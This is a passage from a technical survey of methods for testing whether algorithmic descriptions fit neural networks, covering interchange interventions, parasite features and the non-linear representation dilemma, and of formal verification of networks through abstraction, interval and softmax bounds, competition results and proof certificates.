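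Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, replaces internal states with others that should leave the output unchanged if the hypothesis is right. If the hypothesis is that a site carries only S, then on the input (1, 2, 3) a researcher can replace the site's state with its state on (2, 1, 7), because a + b is 3 in both, and the output should still be 6. If the site actually carries only a, the output becomes 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, which shows that the hypothesis is wrong. A full scrub makes many such replacements at once throughout the network.

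Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that all these tests have the same statistical form. The researcher repeatedly draws an input and an intervention, computes a score for each draw, usually between 0 and 1, and averages the scores.

### Where a description holds and where it fails

An IIA of 78% could mean that about a fifth of swaps fail regardless of the inputs, or that the description is right for some kinds of input and wrong for others. Li and colleagues developed a way to distinguish these cases. They keep only inputs that the model answers correctly, so that any failure comes from the description rather than the model. They then swap states between every pair of inputs in both directions, and link two inputs if both results match the algorithm. A search program looks for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. They then train a classifier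 to predict which group a new input belongs to.

Li and colleagues first tried this on a copy of GPT-2 Small that they had trained to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are simple comparisons between tokens. DAS found a site that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 78%. The inputs split into two groups by whether "A and B" was true. When "A and B" is false, the answer equals C, so a site that holds only C appears to hold the answer. They therefore made "A and B" a separate variable in the algorithm, and a second round of the procedure split it into A and B. They concluded that the network doesn't use "(A or C) and (B or C)", which gives the same answers by a different method.

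A high score within a group can mean very little, though. In the group where "A and B" is true, the final answer is always true, so swaps within the group should never change the output, and even a site that carried no information would pass.

The method gave stronger evidence about Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model from Google. Each prompt contained ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled the cup?" The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by its position in the list. Only 24% of pairs were linked. The group where the hypothesis worked consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements or the last one, and the hypothesis failed mostly on the six in between. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found a similar pattern by hand in 2025. On new inputs, a rule based only on position picked out a group with an IIA of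 90%, and a classifier that read features of the model's activations picked out one with 98%. Many swaps in these groups were between different positions and should have changed the answer, so a site that carried no relevant information would have failed the test. An engineer could treat membership of the group as the assumption in a contract, at least for prompts of this form.

Li and colleagues looked for a part of Llama-3.1-8B's representation of a city that encodes the city's language separately from its country or time zone. The map they trained had an interchange intervention accuracy of only 14.3%. It scored about 98% on two groups of cities, one almost entirely English-speaking and the other almost entirely Spanish-speaking. But swapping one English-speaking city for another should leave the language unchanged, so these scores are weak evidence that this part of the representation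 encodes language. They conclude that the map separates a few large language groups but doesn't capture language in general.

The procedure needs a task and a candidate description to start. Most of the descriptions in these experiments had a single variable, and Li and colleagues expect large, reliable groups to be harder to find when several variables interact.

### Guarantees for the score

An IIA from a sample also has a margin of error. If a researcher fixes the number of swaps, n, in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

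±√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. For 5,000 swaps and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.9 percentage points. But researchers often watch the results come in and stop when the score looks good, or look for more failures like the ones they have already found. The formula doesn't allow for either habit. Someone who checks often enough has a good chance of stopping on a lucky streak.

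Asiaee replaces the single margin with a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after every swap. With 95% probability, all the intervals contain the true value, so the researcher can stop at any time. The simplest version divides the 5% error probability, δ, among all possible stopping points, with 6δ/(π²n²) assigned to the nth. After 5,000 swaps, its margin is 4.6 points, compared with 1.9 for the single margin.

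A second version was much more efficient in Asiaee's experiments. For each possible value of the true score, the software tracks an imaginary gambler who bets against that value. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying their starting money by 20. When a gambler reaches that point, the software rules out the value they bet against.

Researchers who look for failures draw some swaps more often than the declared distribution would. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting the results, so a swap drawn at twice its declared probability counts half as much. Some draws always follow the declared distribution, which limits how large the weights can get. If 30% of draws target suspected failures, no weight exceeds 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43.

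Asiaee tested the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits, with smaller versions of the network as the descriptions. One version kept 256 of the 512 neurons in a hidden layer. When the test swapped each of these neurons with 10% probability, this version agreed with the original about 99% of the time. The betting method needed 64 tests to certify agreement of at least 90%, and the simpler method needed 1,141. When the swap probability was 50%, agreement fell to 69%. A claim that a description is "99% faithful" therefore means little unless the researcher also says how many neurons the test swapped.

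After 357 tests, Asiaee certified that a circuit of 13 attention heads recovers, on average, at least 95% of GPT-2 Small's behaviour on the sentences about Mary and John. But three of those heads alone recovered an estimated 96.4%, compared with 97.2% for all 13, so this score barely distinguishes part of the circuit from the whole.

Targeting suspected failures didn't reduce the number of tests needed in a comparison on the digit network. Ordinary random sampling took a median of 1,217 tests over five runs to certify that a description with about 92% accuracy was above 90%, while sampling that learned from earlier failures took 3,800. Random sampling also needed fewer tests to show that a poor description was below 70%, with a median of 88 compared with 118. Asiaee's correction makes it legitimate to search for failures during a test, but it probably won't make certification faster.

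The guarantee covers only the declared distribution of inputs and swaps. Asiaee also notes that a reliable estimate of the score doesn't establish that the description captures the network's real causal structure.

### Stacking descriptions

Engineers can stack exact descriptions of a network as they stack layers of software. If one algorithm exactly describes the network, and a simpler algorithm exactly describes the first, then the simpler one also exactly describes the network. Geiger and colleagues take this rule from an earlier result about causal models. The rule applies only to interventions that can be translated from the network to the first algorithm, and then from the first algorithm to the simpler one.

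Approximate descriptions can lose accuracy at each level. If two stacked descriptions each agree with the level below on 95% of tests, the two together may agree with the network on only 90%. Agreement could be lower still if the researcher did not test the upper description on the interventions that the lower one passes up to it. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) restates the theory in terms of category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine, and cites earlier work on how error bounds behave in such stacks.

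The usual condition compares complete runs of the network and the algorithm. Lorenz and Tull also describe a stricter condition, which requires each rule of the algorithm to match the part of the network that carries it out. In the addition example, the part that computes S would have to match a + b on its own. An engineer who wanted to replace only that part, as Parnas's programmers could with their storage module, would probably need the stricter condition. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions meet it.

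## Does passing the test show how the network works?

An algorithm's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) depends on the alignment map as well as on the network. Methods such as distributed alignment search (DAS) look for the map that gives the highest IIA, and a flexible enough map can produce the predicted outputs whatever the network does. Researchers tend to conclude from a high IIA that the network works like the algorithm, but the score may come from the map instead.

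### Why an unrestricted map always passes

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved the extreme case. If the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, then every algorithm that solves a task exactly describes every network that solves it, for all swaps of states between inputs. The proof rests on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Finite texts are countable, and so are digital images of a given size.
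2. Every layer has different activations for different inputs, so it loses no information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would make the rest of the network produce it.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network gives the right answer for every input.

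These are fairly mild assumptions for a language model that can do the task. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps all inputs distinct if its numbers have unlimited precision. In some models, certain tokens can never be the most likely output, whatever the activations, but this seems to be rare in practice.

The proof constructs a map. Suppose the network that adds a, b and c starts by adding b and c, but a researcher wants to show that it computes S = a + b first.

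Each input has its own activation, so a look-up table can translate the activation into a value of S. The map then gives the activation new coordinates, one of which stands for S. Ordinary runs produce only countably many activations. Because the real numbers are uncountable, the map can give each activation a unique number in every coordinate, so that any single coordinate identifies the whole input.

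Next, the researcher takes the S coordinate from a run on (4, 5, 6) and puts it into a run on (1, 2, 3). One coordinate now identifies (4, 5, 6) and the others identify (1, 2, 3). No ordinary run produces this combination, so the researcher can define the map to translate it back into any unused activation, and picks one that makes the network output 12, as the algorithm predicts. Infinitely many activations do this, so each combination can have its own and the map stays reversible. Repeating this layer by layer completes the proof.

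The construction doesn't depend on the network's own method. The map stores the algorithm's answer for every swap, and a different map would support equally well the claim that the network adds a and c first. Sutter and colleagues compare this to an extreme form of overfitting. They prove that such a map exists, but this doesn't mean that training would find it.

### Aligning networks that cannot do the task

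To see what training finds, Sutter and colleagues compared linear maps, like those in DAS, with non-linear maps made from a reversible neural network. They first used a version of the shapes puzzle with vectors of four numbers instead of shapes. With linear maps, the algorithm that checks each pair separately fitted the third layer much worse than the earlier ones, which seems to show where the network stores the results. With the non-linear map, the pattern disappeared because the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly. The most complex maps achieved an IIA above 80% even on a network with random weights.

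The experiments on language models used sentences like the one about Mary and John, where the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The models came from Pythia, a family of open models. The versions with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, while those with 31 million and 70 million didn't. Yet the non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. A model with random weights has no method for choosing the right name, so the map must have supplied one. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, which these models don't, so the problem extends beyond the cases that the theorem covers.

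Flexible maps didn't always succeed. The map's IIA was low when the test sentences contained names it hadn't seen in training. On the vector puzzle, an algorithm that first copies one of the four vectors never scored much above 50%, roughly the same as guessing. The map could fit this algorithm to 1,000 training examples but not to 1.28 million, so it probably lacked the capacity to store that many answers. Testing on truly new inputs catches some false descriptions.

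A researcher still has to decide how complex a map to allow. Neural networks may store some variables non-linearly, so allowing only linear maps could lead the researcher to reject a correct description, but allowing complex maps could lead them to accept a false one. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, because researchers have no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept.

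### Parasite features

A linear map can support a false description of a network, even though it can't hold an arbitrary look-up table. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a map can join two unrelated directions in a network's activations, one that separates the inputs by some property and another that changes the output. In the test, the pair behaves like a variable that the network doesn't have.

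Their example is a model that chooses "is" or "are" by whether the subject is singular or plural. Suppose it stores this as a number n, −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and picks a plural verb if n is above 0. Someone now adds a neuron g that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, but doesn't connect it to anything later in the network, so the model behaves exactly as before. Can a researcher "find" a rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs?

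In a swap of one coordinate under a linear map, the base activation h₁ and the source activation h₂ give

h′ = h₁ + [r · (h₂ − h₁)] w

where r is the direction that the map reads and w is the direction in which it writes. The map can combine any two directions for which r · w = 1. Writing activations as (g, n), let r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). The base "The man next to the counter" has the activation (−1, −1), and the source "The woman next to the counter" has (1, −1). They differ by 2 along r, so the swap adds 2 × (1, 1) and produces (1, 1). Since n is now above 0, the model continues with "are". The reverse swap gives (−1, −3) and "is", while a swap between two masculine subjects changes nothing. These swaps all come out as the false rule predicts, although the model never uses gender to choose a verb.

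A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, which makes this harder. In the example, a rotation by 45 degrees would only raise n to 0. But if g took the values −2 and 2, the same rotation would raise n to 1 and the false rule would pass. Sutter and colleagues prove that both kinds of map can find parasites when the groups of inputs are far enough apart and each group is tight enough. Rotations need a wider separation because they can't amplify the difference between groups.

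A map can pass the test in a trained model without an added neuron. In Pythia-1B, Sutter and colleagues trained a map on 400 pairs of sentences to make the verb's number follow the subject's gender. The map, a rotation followed by a small linear adjustment to two coordinates, also worked on held-out sentences. In GPT-2 Medium, an ordinary rotation did about as well as the more flexible map, raising the odds of the wrong verb form more than tenfold. Parasites may therefore also affect standard DAS, although Sutter and colleagues didn't establish that this rotation used one.

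That parasite is harmless because nobody would believe that English verbs agree with gender. A false description of addition could be more convincing. Llama-3.1-8B solves over 99% of two-digit additions, and an earlier benchmark had suggested that it might store whether to carry a one. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the more flexible map appeared to find it at layer 20. In a typical test, the base is "27 and 64", which needs a carry, and the source is "18 and 11", which doesn't. Replacing the base's carry value with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81, and swaps made with the map produced such changes on held-out problems.

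### How to expose a parasite

Sutter and colleagues first checked the carry variable by moving activations around the two-dimensional plane that the map had found and recording how the answer changed. Problems with and without a carry lay at opposite ends of one diagonal, but moving along that diagonal didn't change the answer. Moving along the other diagonal raised or lowered it by ten. When they repeated this check for a genuine variable, whether a subject is singular or plural, each group of sentences lay in the region that produces the matching verb form.

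They also trained maps to make the carry change the answer by other amounts, from 1 to 9. Carrying a one should not add 7 to a sum, for example, but the maps were at least 96.6% accurate for every amount. The success of the map for ten is therefore weak evidence about how the model adds.

Finally, they deleted the two-dimensional plane from the activations. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at 99.1% on average. The model can therefore add almost as well without the plane. This doesn't prove that the model ignores the plane, because other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a deletion. But together the three checks make a strong case that the variable was a parasite. The model might still store the carry somewhere else, perhaps non-linearly.

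Testing on new vocabulary exposed the look-up maps, but it is less useful for detecting parasites. In another experiment, the map made Llama's judgement of a review depend on whether the review was about food or entertainment. It still worked on nouns and adjectives that weren't in its training data, making the target label 37 times as likely relative to the other label. A parasite can generalise because it falsely links two directions that are both real properties of the model.

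Researchers have disputed such cases before. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that swaps can create an illusion by combining a direction the network ignores with one that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may also overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so the overlap doesn't prove a description false. *Parasite Features* relies instead on the two directions being causally unrelated. It is easy to accept that gender and verb number are causally unrelated, but Sutter and colleagues define the term only informally, and it could be hard to judge whether it applies to a variable nobody understands yet.

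### Several descriptions of one network

Even if a researcher rules out look-up maps and parasites, more than one description may remain. Méloux and colleagues found in 2025 that several algorithms can pass the test on the same network, and that one algorithm can fit different parts of it. These algorithms agree on the network's answers, so the choice between them matters mainly to an engineer who wants to change the network. If one algorithm adds a and b first and another adds b and c first, they predict different effects from the same repair.

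In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat two descriptions as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. This lets them compare two models without first writing down what either does.

Their method, Congruity, makes variants of each model by altering components that don't contribute to the behaviour. It then checks whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Similarity here means how well a linear function can turn one set of activations into the other. Each round makes this comparison once for each model. If a model is closer to its own variant in s comparisons over n rounds, then

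congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Two models that use the same method should be closer to their own variants about half the time, which gives one such result per round and a score near 1. Models that are always closer to their own variants score 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on a task with known answers. They wrote by hand six transformers that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count duplicates. Across 100 variants of each, models that used the same method had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods. On the task of completing sentences with the right name, average congruity was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. Earlier studies of circuits had found the same division between the families.

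If Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-160M do the task in the same way, a researcher could save work by studying the smaller model and applying the result to the larger one. But computing Congruity requires knowing in advance which components don't matter, so an error in identifying the circuit could carry over into the score. Congruity also uses a linear measure of similarity. And a high score doesn't show what the shared method is, so two models could be equivalent while researchers have the wrong description of both.

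### Limiting the map

One reply to the dilemma is to keep maps linear and defend that choice with evidence about how networks store information. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy as it trained, while an eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly from the start of training. This suggests the linear maps were tracking something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues find this argument intuitive but admit they can't formalize it. The linear maps' IIA also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves.

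The evidence on how models store information is mixed too. Researchers have found that some language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A linear map can still capture a circle by using two coordinates, so these findings don't rule out linear maps. Other studies report that some models store sentence structure or sequences in ways that linear methods miss. An engineer therefore needs evidence about the particular variable, not just a general belief that features are linear.

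Another reply is to penalise complex maps. Researchers who use probes had the same debate, since a powerful probe can memorise a property instead of detecting it in the activations. Some trained the same probe on arbitrary labels and counted only accuracy above that baseline. Others plotted accuracy against complexity, or measured the information needed to describe the probe. All of these methods could work for alignment maps, and the attempt to make a carry add 7 is a control of the first kind. Searching for maps on a copy of the network with random weights would be another. Such controls can show that a score is worthless, but they don't settle how much extra accuracy would justify a more complex map. Researchers never agreed on that for probes either.

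### Testing every component

A third reply is to ask for more than correct outputs after a swap. DAS trains the map on the final output alone, so it doesn't check whether each step of the algorithm matches a step in the network. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) proposed axioms that require this step-by-step match in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*. They took the idea from abstract interpretation, which analyses programs through simpler approximations of what the programs compute.

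The axioms treat the network as a chain of components and the description as a matching chain of simpler steps. One function translates activations into the description's values, and another translates those values back into activations. Four conditions must each hold for at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs from a chosen distribution:

- **Component equivalence:** given a component's real input, the matching step predicts its translated output.
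- **Prefix equivalence:** the steps, run one after another from the start, predict the translated activation at every later point.
- **Component replaceability:** replacing a single component with its step leaves the network's final output unchanged.
- **Prefix replaceability:** replacing all components up to a given point also leaves the final output unchanged.

For the adding network, the first step would be S = a + b. Component equivalence requires the translated activation to equal a + b, and replaceability requires the rest of the network to give the right total when given an activation rebuilt from that sum.

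The conditions on prefixes are necessary because small errors accumulate along the chain, as they do in stacked descriptions. If each of n steps has an error rate of ε, agreement is guaranteed on only a fraction 1 − nε of inputs. For example, with 20 steps that are each right on 99% of inputs, agreement is guaranteed on only 80%.

Two replacements that are each harmless alone can fail together. After an engineer replaces the first component, the second receives a rebuilt activation that may differ from anything the original network produces. Tests of the second replacement on the original network's activations don't cover that case, so an engineer who wants to replace several components has to test the replacements together.

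These conditions are stricter than a single IIA score, but they don't remove the dilemma. If the translations can be arbitrary functions, a look-up table could satisfy all four conditions for much the same reason it passes a swap test. The conditions compare the description and the network on the same input, so they complement swaps between inputs. They also allow errors on a fraction of inputs, whereas conventional abstract interpretation is meant to cover every input in its domain. Checking the conditions on a sample only estimates how well they hold on the distribution the sample came from.

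### What an engineer can assume

If a map passes the swap test, an engineer can assume that using it to change this site will usually have the predicted effect, at about the measured rate, for inputs and swaps like those in the test. That may be all they need to steer a model. Even a parasite can be useful for this, since the carry map reliably moved Llama's answers by ten.

Assuming that the network normally uses the variable is riskier. An engineer who believed that the carry map showed how Llama carries might delete those directions to stop the model from carrying, and the model would still add correctly. Before basing a repair on such a description, the engineer would need to show that the same search fails on deliberately false algorithms, that the result holds for new kinds of input, and that removing the variable damages the behaviour it supposedly supports. They would also need to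 test the repair itself, because another description that passed the same checks might have predicted a different result.

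## Can a smaller network be verified in place of the real one?

A swap test can only estimate how well a description fits a network, but an engineer who puts a network in an aircraft's collision-avoidance system may want a proof that it never gives a certain dangerous answer. For this proof, the engineer can analyse a simpler network instead, even one that computes its answers differently, provided that its outputs are at least as bad as the original's on every input. If the simpler network never gives the dangerous answer, the original can't either.

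### The verification problem

A neural network verification problem consists of a network N, a set P of inputs and a set Q of forbidden outputs. The task is to find a counterexample, which is an input in P that leads to an output in Q, or to prove that none exists. Anyone with the network can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it once. If no counterexample exists, the property holds throughout P, the declared domain of the proof.

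Researchers often test their methods on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that tell an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions, speeds and directions of the two aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, including "strong left" and "clear of conflict". P might contain every situation in which the other aircraft is far away, and Q might contain every output that recommends a turn.

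P usually contains far too many inputs to test one by one, so verifiers reason about whole groups of inputs. Each hidden neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum z and then applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative sums with zero. If a verifier assumes which sums are positive, the network becomes a linear function, which standard methods can handle easily. The verifier can check every combination of assumptions this way, but n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations, and an ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons. Verifiers can rule out many combinations early, but the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks and properties, so every known exact method may take exponentially longer as networks grow.

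### Interval bounds

A much cheaper method calculates a range for each neuron. Take a network with one input and two hidden neurons:

N(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x), for x between 0 and 1

The first neuron's value lies between 0 and 1 and the second's between 0 and 2, so the output lies between 0 and 3. This one calculation covers every x in the domain.

The upper limit of 3 is exact because both neurons reach their highest values at x = 1. If the network computed ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) instead, the same method would give a range from −1 to 2, although the output always equals x and never exceeds 1. Interval bounds do not account for both neurons depending on the same input. In a network with many layers, the ranges can become too wide to be useful.

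Interval bounds are an over-approximation, since the calculated range includes every output the network can produce and perhaps some it can't. A verifier that relies on them is sound, meaning it never confirms a false property, though it may fail to confirm a true one.

### Merging neurons

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) describes a way to over-approximate a network by merging neurons in the same layer. The smaller network's output is at least as high as the original's on every input, so if it never exceeds a limit, the original's doesn't either.

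To merge two neurons that both push the output up, the method takes the larger of the two weights on each incoming connection and adds the weights on the outgoing ones. In the example, the incoming weights are 1 and 2 and the outgoing weights are both 1. The merged neuron therefore has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 2:

M(x) = 2 · ReLU(2x)

For x between 0 and 1, the smaller network M outputs 4x and the real network N outputs 3x, so M's output is never lower than N's and never exceeds 4. An engineer can therefore show that N never exceeds 5 by analysing only M, which has one neuron instead of two.

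When merging neurons that lower the output, the method keeps the smaller incoming weight. The same neuron may raise the output through one connection and lower it through another, so the method first splits each neuron into as many as four copies, each of which affects the output in only one direction. This doesn't change what the network computes, but it can make the network four times as large. Merging as many neurons as possible then leaves at most four in each hidden layer.

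### False alarms

Suppose the engineer has to show that N never exceeds 3.5. This is true, but M(1) is 4, so a verifier that analyses M reports x = 1 as a counterexample. Running the original network gives N(1) = 3, so the report is a false alarm. The software then splits the merged neuron, which restores the original network in this small example, and tries again. This time the proof succeeds.

| Claim about N | Result for M | What happens next |
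|---|---|---|
| Never exceeds 5 | Holds, since M is at most 4 | The claim is proved for N |
| Never exceeds 3.5 | Fails at x = 1, but N(1) is only 3 | False alarm, so the software splits the neuron |
| Never exceeds 2.5 | Fails at x = 1, and N(1) is 3 | The claim is false |

This procedure is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, and engineers had already used it to verify other kinds of systems. In a larger network, the software splits off one neuron at a time, choosing the one whose merging seems to have contributed most to the false alarm. Each split tightens the bound or leaves it unchanged, and the bound never falls below the original network's output. In the worst case, the software ends up with the original network, and the time spent on the smaller ones is wasted.

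*Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) describes a way to save some of that work. Suppose the verifier has shown that the merged network can't break the property while a certain merged neuron is active. Once that neuron is split in two, the verifier can skip every case in which both resulting neurons are active. This requires changes to the verifier, whereas the original method works with any verifier.

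In their 2019 paper, Elboher and colleagues added merging to an existing verifier, Marabou, and allowed 20 hours for each problem. Of 90 problems about ACAS Xu, Marabou solved 58 with merging and 35 without it. On the problems both versions solved, merging cut the median time from almost 18 hours to about 17 minutes. The researchers also tested 900 robustness problems, in which the verifier had to determine whether a small change to the input could make the network rank a particular different instruction above its original one. Marabou was usually much faster on these with merging, but it solved only 805, compared with 893 without it.

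The final networks weren't always smaller than the originals. In the 90-problem experiment, they averaged 385 neurons, compared with 310 in the originals, because of the copies made at the start. They were still quicker to verify, probably because many of the original neurons remained merged. In the robustness experiment, the final networks averaged only 104 neurons.

### The 2025 competition

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report results for seven tools on 25 groups of problems. A tool earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one. The winner was α,β-CROWN, and these are some of its results:

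| Networks | Parameters | Inputs covered by the property | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of positions, speeds and directions | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Vectors near those of known sentences | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Images with one or more altered pixels | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Images with small changes to the pixels | 175 of 200 |
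| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Images with small changes to the pixels | 129 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Images with small changes to the pixels | 125 of 200 |

Verifiers have improved. Some ACAS Xu problems originally took days and others never finished, but three tools have since solved all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per problem. Other problem sets tested whether a network's estimate of an aircraft part's remaining life falls when it should, and whether predicted settings for a power grid stay within safe limits.

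A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every problem on VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but only 62.5% of those on transformers with fewer than 100,000. Some of the difference comes from the choice of problems. Several of the VGG-16 problems altered just one pixel. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed the transformer problems and left out images that a simple method could already verify, as well as those with easily found counterexamples, so the 62.5% is not an estimate of how many ordinary images a verifier could handle.

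These transformers were also much simpler than a language model, with two or three layers and three attention heads per layer. No problem in the competition involved a model that writes text. In the sentence problems, a language model turned each sentence into a vector, and a small classifier then decided, for example, whether a user was asking if they were talking to a robot. The tools verified only the classifier, for all vectors in a box around the vectors of some rephrasings of a sentence. The proof doesn't cover other rephrasings whose vectors fall outside the box.

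Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools now use much the same method. These tools calculate linear upper and lower bounds for the network's output instead of merging neurons. Such bounds preserve some of the relationships that intervals lose. If the bounds are too loose, the tools divide the problem into cases and calculate tighter bounds for each. Like merging, this method starts with a coarse over-approximation and refines it only where necessary.

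### Softmax attention

Attention is a large part of what makes transformers hard to verify. An attention head gives each position a score s and uses a function called softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of position j = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K))

A ReLU takes a single number as input, but each of these weights depends on all K scores, so raising one score lowers the weight of every other position.

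For example, suppose a head takes a weighted average of the values 0, 3 and 6, and the only known bounds on e^s are 1 and 2 for each position. Each weight must then be between 0.2 and 0.5. If the verifier uses the lowest possible weight for both 3 and 6, it gets a lower bound of 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.8. The true minimum is higher, because reaching 1.8 would require a weight of 0.6 on the first position, which is above the maximum of 0.5.

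Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, showed how to find it exactly. They prove that the output is lowest when every score is at one end of its range, which leaves 2^K combinations to check. They then prove that a verifier can sort the positions by value and consider only combinations in which the lowest values have high scores and the rest have low ones. That leaves K + 1 candidates, which for this example are:

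- no high scores: (0 + 3 + 6) / 3 = 3
- a high score for 0 only: (0 + 3 + 6) / 4 = 2.25
- high scores for 0 and 3: (0 + 6 + 6) / 5 = 2.4
- all high scores: (0 + 6 + 12) / 6 = 3

So the output can't fall below 2.25. With 128 positions, a verifier would have to check 129 candidates instead of 2¹²⁸. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no sound method that knows only the separate range of each score can give a better bound.

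On small networks that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the new method verified 77.8% of the correctly classified images when each pixel could change by up to 0.03, while CROWN, a widely used method, verified 20.3%. On networks that recognise all ten digits, the new method verified 1.2% and CROWN 0.1%. On pictures of clothing, with a full transformer block and changes of up to 0.02, combining the two methods raised the share of verified images from 5.6% to 14.0%.

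The bound is exact only for the softmax step. All the scores depend on the same input, so they may never reach their worst values together, but a verifier that stores a separate range for each score loses this information. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi conclude that tightening the bounds will require tracking such relationships. They tested networks with only one transformer block. Large language models have dozens, and the looseness would probably build up with each block.

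### Checking the verifier's work

A sound method can still produce false proofs if the software that implements it has bugs. One group of 50 problems in the 2025 competition tested for such bugs with properties that were all false but had hard-to-find counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but two other tools reported proofs for 12 and 18 of the false properties. On the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, the tool NNV reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples, so the two disagreed on at least 19. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the disagreement.

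Another problem is that most proofs treat the network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another.

A proof certificate lets a third party check a result without trusting the verifier. A counterexample is its own certificate. To show that no counterexample exists, the verifier has to record every case it considered and why each one is safe, and this record can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

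In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose a certificate that mostly concerns a smaller network. One part proves that the smaller network has the property, and the other proves that the smaller network over-approximates the original, so together they prove the property for the original. The verifier Marabou can already produce certificates for ordinary networks, and the researchers show how to adapt this to the smaller ones. Their main contribution is a way to certify the over-approximation.

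They use a method of merging from another verifier, CORA, which removes neurons and puts the range of their combined effect in their place. In the earlier example, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, so removing it gives

ReLU(2x) + [0, 1]

This never exceeds 3, so it proves the claim about 3.5 that raised a false alarm with M. At x = 0, though, it is looser than M, allowing outputs up to 1 when M gives the correct value, 0. The range [0, 1] holds only for x between 0 and 1, so the certificate is valid only there.

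The checker needs the original network, the property, the smaller network and the certificate. It recalculates the ranges of the removed neurons and confirms that the smaller network allows for them. It doesn't have to work out which neurons to merge, so it can be a simple, slow program that uses exact arithmetic. The recipient then has to trust only the checker, not the verifier or the merging software. But the recipient still needs the original network's weights, so someone who uses a model through an API couldn't check a certificate this way. Elboher and colleagues expect the certificates to be smaller but haven't yet implemented the method or measured the savings.

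### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

The methods above don't require anyone to understand the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, investigated whether understanding it makes a proof shorter. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP block, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They wanted to prove a minimum accuracy, with every possible input equally likely, rather than rule out a forbidden output.

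There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to run each network on all of them. Doing so proved an average accuracy of 99.92%. This is the longest proof, and it would quickly become impractical with longer lists or more possible numbers.

The researchers then studied the weights and found a simple method. The attention head gives larger numbers much more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies what it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof can use these facts to avoid checking every list. For example, the researchers could check only lists with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and assume the worst about the order. They wrote 102 versions of the proof, which used the explanation to different degrees:

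| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Treat attention and copying separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern within each part | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

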